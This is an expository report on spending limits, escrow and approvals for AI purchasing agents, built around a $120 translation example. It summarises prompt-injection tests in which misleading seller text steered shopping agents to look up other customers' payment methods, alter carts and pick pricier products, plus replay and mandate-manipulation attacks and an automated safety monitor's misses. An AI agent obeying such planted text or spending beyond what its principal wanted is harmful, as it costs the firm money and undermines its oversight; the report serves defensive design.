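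If a reserved payment fails, the firm will want the $120 back in its budget, but restoring it too early could let the agent spend it twice. Suppose the payment software signs a transfer, receives no response for a minute and restores the money. The agent spends the $120 elsewhere, and then the first transfer goes through.

Wang's AESP releases a reservation only if signing doesn't complete. Once the signed transaction has left the signing process, the amount stays deducted because the agent could still send the transaction to the network. This is safe but can leave some of the budget unused, since a signed payment that nobody submits counts against the budget until the period ends.

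Blackburn and colleagues also allow a reservation to end through cancellation or expiry. This frees more of the firm's budget, but the reservation must outlast the payment authorisation. If the authorisation is valid for five minutes and the reservation for two, the agent can spend the same money twice during the remaining three minutes. A reasonable rule is to release the $120 once the authorisation has expired and the credential provider confirms that no payment went through.

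Payments that need a person's approval need reservations too. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the software reserves the money before it asks for approval, so the money is still available when the manager says yes. But unless the request expires, a manager who ignores it for a week ties up the money for that long.

### Retries and refunds

Engineers call the unique request number in a spend intent an idempotency key. It guards against paying twice after a lost reply, but only if every attempt at the same payment uses the same key. When the server receives a key again, it returns the earlier result instead of starting another payment.

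*A Server-Side Model for Gating Agent-Initiated Human-Sourced Asynchronous HTTP Tasks* (Choo, 2026) applies this to a seller whose work is expensive to undo, such as a translator. The server creates at most one task for each key it retains. It also stores a hash of the request, so it can detect when the same key arrives with a different order. Each payment challenge has its own single-use number, because the key identifies the job but does not by itself stop someone from replaying an old payment.

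If the server deletes its keys after a day, a retry on the second day looks like a new job. The same can happen if the agent makes up a new key for each attempt. If the agent had spent only $250 so far, both $120 payments would fit the budget, so the cap wouldn't stop the duplicate. The payment software should therefore create the key from the task and keep it for at least as long as anyone might retry.

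A timeout can leave it unclear whether a payment has gone out. Blackburn and colleagues require the software to check the payment's status with the payment system, using the key and the payment's reference number, before it submits anything new. The reservation should stay in place until that status is known.

AP2's budget rule doesn't cover refunds. Suppose the translation agent returns $120 in April for a job from March. Adding the refund to April's budget would let the firm's agent spend $1,120 that month. Adding it to March's budget is safer because April's limit stays at $1,000. If the refund is for a payment made the same month, the firm could add it back to the budget once the money arrives, up to the amount of the original payment. With a prefunded balance, refunded money automatically becomes available to spend again, so the firm needs a separate record of the month's total if it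 doesn't want the agent to spend it.

### Across the end of a month

A calendar-month budget resets on the first of the month, however much the agent spent the day before. With a $1,000 cap, an agent can spend $1,000 on 31 March and another $1,000 on 1 April without breaking the rules. If an attacker controls the agent, the firm can lose $2,000 in two days.

A rolling limit closes this gap by counting spending over the previous 30 days at every request. After spending $1,000 on 31 March, the agent would have to wait until 30 April to spend again. But the limit no longer matches the firm's monthly accounts, and employees may find it hard to work out how much the agent can spend on a given day.

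Wang combines the two, with rolling limits for 24 hours and seven days and a calendar-month limit. If the firm added a rolling weekly limit of $300, the agent could spend at most $300 in the two days around the month's end, and the monthly accounts would still work. A rolling limit doesn't control how fast the agent spends within the period. Wang acknowledges that an attacker could spend the rest of the daily budget within seconds of the start of permitted hours.

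The firm also has to choose a time zone. At 9 p.m. in New York on 31 March, it is already 1 April in UTC, the standard time that many servers use. A payment at that hour would count against March's budget in the firm's accounts but April's on the server.

### One budget that turns into several

If a firm means to limit an agent to $1,000 across all approved payees, but the software gives each payee a separate $1,000 budget, the agent can spend $3,000 across three payees. *Amend a mandate*, Dakota's documentation for an early-access feature of its payments platform, explains that each payee has its own budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling, so adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the mandate limits either the total amount or the number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as an addition, because the new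 payee starts with nothing spent.

A limit on the number of payments caps total spending only if each payment also has a maximum. For example, an agent limited to five payments of up to $200 each can spend at most $1,000.

Replacing a mandate can also create a second budget. If the firm has spent $850, cancels the mandate to correct a payee's name and signs a new one for $1,000, the agent may spend $1,850 in total. Dakota avoids this by letting a customer amend a mandate without resetting the amount spent. In its example, an agent that has used 9,000 of a 10,000 limit has 11,000 left when the limit rises to 20,000. If the firm instead cuts its budget to $800 after spending $850, the agent can't pay anyone for the rest of the month, which may surprise a manager who only meant to slow its spending.

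Using several currencies can multiply a budget in the same way. Wang's protocol keeps a separate total for each digital currency and doesn't convert between them, so a firm that sets a limit of 1,000 in each of two dollar stablecoins has authorised about $2,000.

### When any policy may approve

If a firm has several spending policies, Wang's rule lets an agent make any payment that at least one of them permits. Suppose the usual policy allows $200 a payment and $1,000 a month, while an emergency policy allows $500 a payment and $5,000 a month. The emergency policy would permit a $450 payment that the usual policy forbids. If both policies cover the same payees, the usual policy no longer limits spending, because the agent can rely on the emergency policy instead.

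Wang chose this rule because it lets a firm write one policy for each supplier. Whoever sets the policies must avoid making any of them too broad, and the protocol requires a human to authorise changes that widen an agent's permissions. Blackburn and colleagues do the opposite and require a payment to satisfy every constraint that applies.

Requiring every policy to approve each payment would be safer, but it doesn't work when each policy covers one supplier. A payment to the translation agent would fail the policy for payee B, and vice versa. The firm can instead require each payment to pass at least one supplier's policy and the $1,000 monthly cap.

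### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

Suppose the purchasing agent has $300 left and starts three sub-agents to buy different parts of a job, giving each permission to spend up to $300. A check that compares each permission with the original will pass, because no sub-agent has more authority than the purchasing agent, but together the sub-agents can spend $900.

The Agent Identity Protocol, presented in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), has this gap. It lets agents pass on part of their authority in signed tokens, and each agent in the chain can narrow the permission it received but can't widen it. A token sets a budget ceiling, but Prakash states that the verifier doesn't track cumulative spending and leaves the total to the software that runs the agents. Unless that software tracks the total, even $900 isn't a firm limit, because a sub-agent could use the same token for several purchases before the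 token expires.

Prakash reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attacks in a test, but none of them involved several valid tokens that together exceeded a budget. The six types of attack included forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the permission. In a separate test, the software also rejected every attempt to widen a token's authority, including by raising its budget. However, three sub-agents with $300 each could together exceed the overall budget without raising the budget of any token.

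Leaving the total out of the token lets a verifier check the signed token on its own machine, without contacting anyone else. This check took about 0.05 milliseconds in Prakash's faster implementation. A running total requires every verifier to consult the same record, which takes longer and adds a service that can fail, but the delay hardly matters for $120 translations.

Wang solves the problem by reserving each sub-agent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget. The purchasing agent could give its three sub-agents $100 each, or give one of them $200 and another $100. If it gave the first one $300, nothing would be left for the others. Every payment by a sub-agent also counts against the parent's budget, so the group can't exceed the original limit.

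Dividing a budget among sub-agents in advance can block a purchase that the full budget would cover. If three sub-agents get $100 each, none can buy a $120 translation. The alternative is to let all three draw on the shared $300 and reserve money only when one makes a purchase. That uses the budget more fully, but one faulty sub-agent can spend everything before the others start. Fixed shares make more sense when the sub-agents read untrusted material or belong to another company.

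### Cancelling a mandate while payments are in progress

Cancelling a mandate stops the agent from starting new payments, but some earlier ones may still go through. When a person freezes an agent in Wang's protocol, the signing process rejects the agent's pending requests and signs nothing more. The freeze doesn't recall transactions that have already left the signing process, money already in escrow or token allowances the firm has granted, which the firm has to revoke separately on the blockchain. Cancelling a card number generally doesn't stop a merchant from collecting a payment the issuer has already authorised.

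Cancellation also takes time to reach everyone who relies on the mandate. Checking the mandate's status online before every payment is most reliable, but some verifiers use a recent copy of the status instead. Blackburn and colleagues limit the copy's age according to the payment's risk and require a live check for the riskiest payments. If a verifier accepts a copy up to 15 minutes old and the firm cancels at 10:00, the agent might still get a payment approved at 10:14.

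Prakash relies mainly on tokens that expire in under an hour, with an optional revocation list for sensitive uses. The short lifetime spares verifiers from checking a list, but a stolen token works until it expires. Without a running total of spending, a one-hour token could allow large losses in that hour.

Reservations show the firm how much it could still lose. If it has spent $850, has another $120 reserved and then blocks all new approvals, its total for the month cannot exceed $970. Without reservations, the firm would have to ask each payee which payments are still on their way.

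### What the APEX experiment measured

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a small payment system with a budget. An agent asks for data, receives a price, pays, and collects the data with a single-use token. The payments imitate India's UPI bank transfers, but no real money moves. The agent can spend up to $10 per request and $100 per day.

The experiment compared three versions of the system: one without payments, one with payments but no cap, and one with payments and a cap. Each version ran through six scenarios twice. The table compares the two versions with payments. Its spending figures appear to cover only one of the two runs, since 20 normal requests at $10 each come to $200.

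| Scenario | Requests in both runs | Spending without cap | Spending with cap | Success rate with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 40 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Overspending | 30 | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
| Reused token | 20 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Invalid token | 20 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Token close to expiry | 10 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Retry with the same key | 10 | $50 | $50 | 100% |

The cap reduced spending from $550 to $400, or by 27.3%. The entire $150 saving came from fifteen $10 requests that the system refused in each run, ten of them normal and five in the overspending scenario. The reused and invalid tokens failed with or without the cap.

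The percentage therefore depends on how much the test agents tried to buy. In that scenario, the cap would have saved nothing if each run had included ten normal requests instead of twenty, and would have cut spending by 90% if each had included a hundred. The useful finding is that the software stopped spending at $100 each time, as designed.

Uddin and colleagues also report that 52.8% of requests succeeded with the cap, and their abstract describes this as the rate for legitimate requests. It is actually the plain average of the six success rates, including two scenarios in which every request was an attack that ought to fail. Leaving those out and counting individual requests gives 60 successes out of 90, or about 67%. In normal use, the cap refused half of the requests. (The scenarios add up to 130 requests per version, although the paper gives 120.)

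The experiment didn't measure what the requests were worth, so we can't tell whether those refusals were good or bad. Uddin and colleagues give a formula for the ideal choice, the set of requests with the highest total value that fits within the budget. Their software instead accepts requests in order of arrival until the money runs out. An agent that spends $950 on routine lookups early in the month would have to refuse an urgent $120 translation later.

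The experiment also didn't test simultaneous requests. Checking the budget before recording a payment isn't enough to prevent overspending, though Uddin and colleagues claim it is. As the requests for $120 and $100 showed, both checks can happen before either payment is recorded. APEX may have this weakness, because in the sequence they describe, the budget check comes before the database transaction that settles the payment. The experiment ran on one machine with a simple database, and none of the six scenarios sent competing requests for the last of the budget.

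AESP has no comparable results yet. Wang reports that the software has 208 tests, which check that its parts work as designed. Wang also plans an experiment with 1,000 unauthorised requests and 500 legitimate ones, and the target is to block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests automatically. About 950 of them break a rule that the software already checks, so correct code should meet the target on those alone. Each of the other 50 or so obeys every rule, but together they form a suspicious pattern, such as using up the daily budget within minutes. These would be a much harder test.

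## Which unwanted payments the limits block, and when to ask a person

A payment can be correctly signed, go to an approved payee and fit the budget, and still be one the firm didn't want. Suppose the translation agent sells a standard service for $120 and a premium one for $190. If something in the seller's listing leads the purchasing agent to buy the premium service, the payment is still under the $200 limit, so the credential provider has no reason to refuse it.

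The signature covers the finished order, but not the listings and messages the agent read before choosing, and sellers write much of that text. Louck and colleagues point out that AP2's designers consider prompt injection impossible to prevent. The designers rely on the mandate's constraints to limit the damage.

### Testing AP2's sample agent

Louck and colleagues ran the AP2 0.2 sample software unchanged, with an honest customer and wallet, and put misleading text in a dishonest seller's product descriptions. They used the sample agent for human-present purchases, which sets no constraints, with 51 invented users and no real money.

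| What the text changed | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The contents of the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Which of the listed products the agent chose | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

These rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not how often ordinary purchases go wrong. The researchers rewrote the text over three rounds, and the success rate rose from 32% to 90% for the lookups and from 14% to 56% for the carts. The last row also uses a different model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the product-choice attack worked only 23.3% of the time.

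A more capable model doesn't reliably resist the product-choice attack, and a firm can't infer resistance from a model's price or size. The attack succeeded against all seventeen Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, including 67.1% for the large Gemini 3.1 Pro preview. It succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because that model tended to check the claim with the seller or suggest another product.

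Models may resist planted instructions better than false claims. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation, paid for by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three recent Claude models with an automated safety check switched on. The product-choice attack relies on the agent believing a false claim about the products, so it contains no instruction for the agent to ignore.

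Filtering sellers' text is also unreliable. Louck and colleagues' filter wrongly blocked 12% of the harmless texts in a 50-text stress test. When attackers could see whether it had blocked their text and try again, they got 79% of the instructions to change the cart past it.

### What each check stopped

The researchers then tested manipulated purchases from 27 models against AP2's payee list and amount range. They also designed their own checks, which compare the signed cart with what the seller displayed.

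| Manipulation | Successful attacks | What the checks did |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised after display | 534 | An amount ceiling at the displayed price rejected all of them |
| Unrequested item added | 597 | The ceiling rejected none; comparing the cart with the listing caught the extra item |
| More expensive product promoted | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |
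| Product choice changed by a misleading claim (separate test, two models) | 68 | Checks on the payee, the cart and the mandates rejected none |

The payee list is the most dependable of these checks. There were at most 648 redirection attempts (24 scenarios for each of 27 models), so nearly all of them would have succeeded without the list. The firm's list of three payees should work equally well.

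The result for the amount ceiling is less reassuring for the firm, because the test set the ceiling at exactly the seller's displayed price of $349. The seller charged $401.35, which is 15% more. The same increase would raise the price of a $120 translation to $138, well below the firm's $200 ceiling. To catch that overcharge, the firm's software has to compare the charge with the price quoted for that job.

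The ceiling missed the add-ons because the total stayed at the displayed amount. AP2's line-items constraint should catch them too, but this test didn't include it.

To compare a cart with a listing, software saves each product's ID, price and currency when the seller displays it. Before payment, it checks that every item in the cart matches a saved product, price and currency, that the quantity doesn't exceed the request, that the items add up to the total, and that the payee is the seller who displayed the product. It can accept tax, delivery charges and discounts if they appear as separate lines that the seller displayed or the customer authorised.

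Louck and colleagues report no wrongly rejected carts, which is plausible for checks that only compare IDs and do arithmetic. In ordinary use, a cart would fail the check if the seller added an undisplayed delivery charge at the last moment, though the firm may well want to know about that. The design relies on an honest shopping agent to save the listing, so an attacker who controls the agent could save a false one. The firm should have separate software fetch and store the listing.

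No mandate constraint can stop the agent from looking up another customer's payment methods, because the lookup happens before there is a cart to check. The researchers propose that the credential provider identify the customer from the login session, so the agent never supplies an account name. The provider would then issue a token that works once, for one order and one payee. They support this remedy with a machine-checked proof on a small model of the system rather than a measured success rate.

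### When a misleading claim changes the choice

If the agent buys the wrong product at its displayed price, the order contains no error for a program to find. The only visible sign of the mistake is that a cheaper product would have met the request.

Louck and colleagues propose a confirmation rule. Software finds the cheapest listed product that meets the customer's stated requirements and asks the customer to confirm if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated choices, as it was bound to, because the promoted product was always more expensive.

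The rule also interrupts people who want the more expensive product. In a test of 24 such requests, the software asked for confirmation on all 16 that stated no budget and on none of the 8 that did, because the rule treats a stated budget as permission to spend up to that amount.

Under the researchers' rule, a stated budget switches off the prompt for manipulated purchases too. This contradicts their claim that stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts and leaves the protection intact. They report no test of manipulated choices priced within a stated budget. If the firm's $200 limit counts as a stated budget, the $190 premium translation raises no prompt. Five of them in a month would cost $950 instead of $600, so the firm would lose $350 without breaking any limit.

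A tight budget helps because it blocks products priced above it. With a budget of $130 for this job, the agent can't buy the $190 service, and a manipulated choice can cost the firm at most $10 more than the standard price. The firm could also keep the confirmation rule on when there is a budget, and ask a person whenever the chosen service costs, say, $20 more than the cheapest suitable one, but this would bring back some of the unnecessary prompts. For routine jobs, it is simpler to list only the standard service's product ID in the mandate, so the agent can't choose a different service.

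The confirmation rule also misses a bad product that is the cheapest option, and an unwanted accessory that the seller has bundled into a single product. It would also miss a seller who removes the standard service from the listing, leaving no cheaper option to compare against. A record of what the firm paid last time would help catch this last case.

### Stopping a second use of the same authorisation

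An attacker can also cause an unwanted payment without influencing the agent. Suppose someone copies the authorisation for the $120 translation from a log and submits it again. The signature is still valid, and the hash still matches the order. The budget has $880 left, so it doesn't stop the second payment either.

To prevent this replay, each authorisation contains a unique number, which whoever checks the authorisation records and accepts only once. As with a budget reservation, checking and recording the number must be one atomic operation.

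A single-use check doesn't help if a thief submits the authorisation first, so the checker also has to confirm that the request comes from the right agent, for the right task and payee. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested both checks at eBay in a simulation based on an earlier version of AP2. The single-use check alone stopped repeated payments but not the use of an authorisation for a different payee or task. The check on agent, task and payee alone stopped that misuse but not repeated payments. Together they stopped every simulated attack.

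The perfect score mainly shows that the code follows its rules, because the attacks tested were the ones the rules forbid. The measured verification delay is more informative. It was about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second, so speed is no reason for a payment provider to omit these checks.

Lan and colleagues' system stores each number for 60 seconds and rejects authorisations older than that. A provider that accepts authorisations for an hour has to store the numbers for at least an hour. Neither check helps if a manipulated agent signs a new, valid authorisation for something the firm doesn't want.

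### What an AP2 deployment has to get right

AP2 0.2 added defences against replay, but they work only if the companies involved implement them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to this version and sets out eight security requirements.

| Requirement | What it means for the $120 translation |
|---|---|
| Faithful display | The trusted surface shows the employee the exact limits and records the approval |
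| Known signer | Each checker confirms that the signing key belongs to someone authorised to use it |
| Independent checks | The credential provider and the payee each run their own checks |
| Linked documents | Both closed mandates match the same signed order and their own open mandates |
| Enforced constraints | The checkers test the purchase against every limit in the open mandates |
| Protected keys and settings | Only authorised holders can use the keys, and attackers can't change where requests go |
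| Single use | A closed mandate pays once; an open one allows more payments only within its recurrence and budget limits |
| Kept evidence | Mandates, orders and receipts remain available and unaltered for a dispute |

The single-use requirement matters more when several agents share a mandate. Aviv and colleagues scored the risk of replay at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for a group, because a group can submit the same permission several times at once.

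A deployment could enforce every limit and still make an unwanted payment, because the limits may be wrong. In one demonstration, a customer asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Misleading terms from the seller lead the agent to draft a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no payee list. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as headroom for checkout, the customer approves, and the seller charges $80, with every signature valid.

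Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, not a language model, compare the draft with the customer's request. The trusted surface should refuse a ceiling above the customer's figure, show the exact maximum and state plainly if the agent may pay anyone. They ran these attacks on a system they built themselves, because no complete public AP2 deployment existed, so their results show that the failures are possible but not how common they would be.

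### Why people approve bad requests

In the camera example, asking a person didn't prevent the loss. The best measurements of how carefully people check agents' requests come from programming, where Anthropic's Claude Code asks developers to approve certain commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and the company later reported 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people were careless.

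An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During each session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for payments. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas an employee may check a request to spend the firm's money more carefully. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But the decline over a session is a good reason to keep requests few.

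Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests. A user may reject a plan just to get a better one, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, an employee might give more thought to one list of the week's proposed purchases than to twenty separate pop-ups.

### Choosing an approval threshold

A firm can start by counting how many approval requests each threshold would produce. Suppose that in March the purchasing agent buys six translations at $120 each, two glossaries at $60 each and 400 data lookups at five cents each, for a total of $860.

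| Ask a person about | Requests in March | Share of spending reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 408 | 100% |
| Payments of $50 or more | 8 | 98% |
| Payments of $100 or more | 6 | 84% |
| Payments of $150 or more | 0 | 0% |

The $50 threshold is the obvious choice here because a person can review nearly all the money in eight requests. To stop an attacker from splitting a large purchase into $49 payments, the software should also ask a person for approval when unreviewed payments add up to $50.

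A firm with more purchases may need to weigh the cost of each request. Asking is worthwhile if:

chance the payment is unwanted × chance the reviewer notices × amount at stake > cost of the reviewer's time + cost of the delay

Suppose 2% of payments are unwanted, the reviewer notices half of those, and each review takes 50 cents' worth of time. If the delay costs nothing, asking a person saves money on payments above $50. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as in the programming experiment, that threshold rises to about $184. The 2% is a guess, which a firm would have to replace with the rate from its own records. It could measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting a fake bad request, as the experiment did.

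An hour's wait for approval is fine for a translation due on Friday, but it holds up an agent that needs a five-cent lookup to continue its work. The software should request approval before the agent signs a short-lived authorisation, which could otherwise expire before the manager replies. If nobody answers, the software should refuse the payment.

The amount shouldn't be the only factor in deciding when to ask a person. The consultancy Thoughtworks suggests also considering how uncertain a purchase is and whether the firm can reverse it. It would add checks for new suppliers, long contracts, sensitive data and unusual buying patterns, and might require a person's approval for irreversible purchases of any size. This is professional opinion, not backed by measurements, but it fits how payments work. For example, a firm that can dispute card charges can set a higher approval threshold for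 cards than for stablecoins.

The request should make a bad purchase easy to spot. For the premium translation, the employee could see the $190 price beside the $120 price of the standard service and decide whether to pay $70 more. The firm's software should take both prices from the saved listing, because the agent's explanation may repeat the seller's misleading claim.

### Letting a second model approve spending

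A second AI model could review payments without getting tired. Anthropic tried something similar in *Project Vend* (2025), where an AI agent ran a small office shop. In the second phase, the company added an AI manager that had to approve the agent's financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the manager hadn't helped much and may have hurt the business.

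The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Both were willing to agree to a fixed-price contract for onions until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Requiring the shop agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one change. It also provides little evidence about outgoing payments, because the shop agent had to check with a person before every purchase.

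Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code did much better, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It also uses a Claude model, so a reviewer can be useful even if it shares a model family with the agent. The check has a narrower job than the shop manager and receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A payment reviewer could likewise receive the employee's request, the mandate and the proposed payment, but not the purchasing agent's arguments for it.

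In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake by treating a request for a translation as consent to the premium service.

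Claude Code stops and asks a person after three of its actions are refused in a row, or twenty in a session. A firm could apply a similar rule to its purchasing agent, since repeated attempts at forbidden payments suggest a fault or an attack. For expensive or irreversible purchases, a second model is better used alongside a person than in place of one.

### Permitted purchases that cause harm together

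Some purchases are harmless individually but cause problems together. Thoughtworks warns that ten permitted purchases could leave a company dependent on one supplier, spread its sensitive data across several services or commit it to overlapping contracts. A budget cap won't catch these problems if the payments are small.

Suppose the purchasing agent signs up for a translation subscription at $90 a month with a one-year minimum term. The first payment is under the $200 limit and uses 9% of the monthly budget, but the firm now owes $1,080, more than the agent may spend in a month. None of AP2's ten constraints covers the length of a contract. The firm's own software could count the full $1,080 when deciding whether to ask a person, and record the renewal date so that somebody can cancel in time.

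Dependence on a supplier builds up more slowly. If the translation agent is always a little cheaper than its rivals, the purchasing agent may give it every job, and the firm may have no tested alternative when the price rises. A manager could review each payee's share of spending every three months. To protect sensitive data, the firm needs a record of which documents each payee has received, because several extracts that are harmless on their own can together reveal an unannounced product.

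Automated tools have trouble finding such combinations. Aviv and colleagues catalogued a related threat, in which several sub-agents each take a permitted step but together exceed what the customer wanted. Their security scanner missed it in every run, even though they had built both the scanner and the system it examined.

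## Holding payment in escrow until the work is accepted

Spending limits and approvals help the firm decide whether to pay, but they don't ensure that it receives the translation. If the firm pays the $120 first, the translation agent can keep the money and send nothing. If the agent delivers first, the firm can keep the translation and never pay. Companies that know each other can accept either order because they want to do business again and can sue if necessary. Two agents that have never dealt with each other have no existing relationship to preserve, and hardly anyone would sue over $120.

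With escrow, the firm hands the $120 to a third party or a program before the translator starts. The translator can see the money is there, and the firm knows the translator can't collect it until somebody accepts the work.

### Whom both sides have to trust

Escrow requires each side to trust whoever holds the money and whoever decides if the work is acceptable (the evaluator). Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can serve as a written agreement, an escrow holder and a court at once. Xu's example is a computation that comes with a cryptographic proof, which the program can check. No such proof exists for the quality of a translation, so a person, a company or a model has to judge it, and the program only carries out that decision.

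*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines the rules for a smart contract that holds the payment for a job. It was proposed in February and was still a draft in November. The standard would call the firm the "client" and the translator the "provider". The firm names one evaluator when it creates the job, and the draft has no procedure for replacing that evaluator.

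The evaluator may be a company, another program or the firm itself. Crapis and colleagues say the translator is protected because the client can't withdraw the money alone once the job has started. If the firm is its own evaluator, that protection disappears, because the firm can reject the job at any time and take back the $120. A translator who accepts those terms has to trust the firm to pay, much as if there were no escrow.

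The sample code published with the draft also has an administrator, who can change the fees and replace the program that holds everyone's money. Both sides should therefore find out who has the administrator's key. (A company that holds other people's money may also need a licence.)

### The states of an escrowed job

A job under the draft is always in one of six states.

| State | Who may act | Deadline | If nobody acts |
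|---|---|---|---|
| Open: the two sides are agreeing terms | Either side sets the price; the firm pays in or cancels | None in the draft; the sample code refuses money after the job's expiry time | Nothing happens, and no money is at risk |
| Funded: the contract holds $120 | The translator submits work; the evaluator may reject the job | The expiry time | Anyone can then trigger a refund to the firm |
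| Submitted: the translator has reported delivery | The evaluator accepts or rejects | The same expiry time | Anyone can then trigger a refund to the firm, even if the work is good |
| Completed | Nobody | None | The translator already has the money, minus fees |
| Rejected | Nobody | None | The firm already has any money it paid in |
| Expired | Nobody | None | The firm already has its refund |

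Acceptance and payment happen in one step, so the evaluator can't accept the translation and then hold back the money. If the job expires, the $120 stays in escrow until the firm or someone else requests the refund, because a smart contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction.

When the translator submits the work, the contract records only a short reference to it, such as a hash of the file. It can't verify that the firm received the file or that the file contains a translation.

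When the firm pays under the draft, it states the price it expects, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The sample code leaves out this check and lets only the translator set the price, so a dishonest translator could raise it from $120 to $180 just before the firm's payment arrives. The firm can protect itself by setting the contract's token allowance to exactly $120, because the contract can't take more than that.

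The translator faces a different risk. When creating a job, the firm may attach a "hook", an extra program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. A hook can block acceptance but not the refund, so a dishonest firm could receive the translation, block its acceptance, wait for the job to expire and take its money back. The sample code allows only hooks that the administrator has approved, but the draft suggests such a list without requiring it, so a careful translator checks the hook before starting work.

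### Fees on the $120 job

The draft allows a platform fee, and the sample code adds one for the evaluator. Neither sets a rate. With a platform fee of 2% and an evaluator fee of 3%, acceptance would divide the $120 like this:

- $2.40 to the platform
- $3.60 to the evaluator
- $114.00 to the translator

If the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires, the firm gets the full $120 back and nobody earns a fee. (Both sides also pay small blockchain transaction charges.)

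This gives the evaluator a reason to accept bad work, since a careful rejection takes just as long as an acceptance and earns nothing. If the firm is its own evaluator, it gets the $3.60 back. The sample code also applies the fee rates in force when the evaluator accepts the work, not when the firm paid in, so an administrator could raise the fees during the job, up to 100% of the payment, at the translator's expense.

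Developers testing an evaluator report in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum that they replaced the percentage with a fixed fee per evaluation for jobs with small budgets, and added a two-day delay mechanism. A fixed fee would remove the bias towards acceptance if the evaluator earned it whatever the verdict.

### A missed deadline, and what silence means

The draft has only one deadline for both delivery and evaluation. The firm wants the translation by Friday at 5 p.m. and might make that the expiry time. If the translator then delivers at 4 p.m. and the evaluator doesn't look until Monday, the firm can reclaim its $120 at 5 p.m. on Friday and keep the translation.

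A fairer arrangement is to put Friday in the job description as the delivery date and set the expiry for the following Wednesday. The evaluator then has three working days to decide, and can reject a translation as late if it arrives on Saturday. If nothing arrives by Friday, the evaluator can reject the job immediately. If the evaluator does nothing, the firm has to wait until Wednesday to get its money back, and the $120 stays reserved in its monthly budget until then.

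After the job expires on Wednesday, neither the draft nor the sample code stops the translator from submitting work, or the evaluator from accepting it, as long as nobody has claimed the refund. A late translation might still earn the full price if the evaluator accepts it before the firm claims the refund, so the firm's software should claim it as soon as the job expires.

Under these rules, a buyer who says nothing after delivery gets the money back, which gives them a reason to ignore good work. An escrow can instead pay the seller unless the buyer objects within, say, three days. The draft allows this, because the evaluator may be a program, and that program could accept any work the buyer hasn't objected to. However, a dishonest translator could then send gibberish and hope that nobody opens the file. A firm whose software checks every delivery on arrival can safely offer payment by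 default, which should also make it more attractive to sellers. A firm that checks its deliveries only once a week shouldn't offer it, because the three days could pass before anyone looks.

Both sides can suffer if the evaluator doesn't respond. Someone in the *ERC-8183* thread asked why the client can't release the money itself, since that would be faster and more private when nobody disagrees. Under the current draft, a satisfied firm whose evaluator has disappeared must wait for expiry, take the refund and pay the translator separately. There is a good case for allowing early release, since it would risk only the firm's own money. But an attacker who took over the purchasing agent could then release payment without receiving any work, so the firm would want a person or separate software to approve the release.

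### How a card payment on delivery compares

A card payment that the translator captures on delivery resembles escrow, because the bank sets the $120 aside before the work starts. But the translator decides when to collect, no evaluator checks the work first, and the firm can object only after the payment.

If the firm does nothing after delivery, the translator therefore keeps any payment it has captured. The draft would instead return the money if nobody accepted the work. But acceptance under the draft is final, whereas the firm may still dispute a captured payment through a chargeback.

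For a $120 job with an established translator, paying by card is probably simpler. Escrow is more useful for stablecoin payments, which the firm can't recover through a bank.

### Partial delivery and milestones

Suppose the translator delivers 600 of the 1,000 words and stops. At 12 cents a word, that is $72 worth of work, but the draft lets the evaluator either release the full $120 or refund all of it. The firm overpays by $48 if the evaluator accepts the work, and the translator gets nothing for 600 good words if the evaluator rejects it. The two sides could agree that the evaluator will reject the work and the firm will pay the $72 separately, but then the translator has to trust the firm to pay. Crapis and colleagues mention payment splitting as a possible use for a hook but don't show how it would work.

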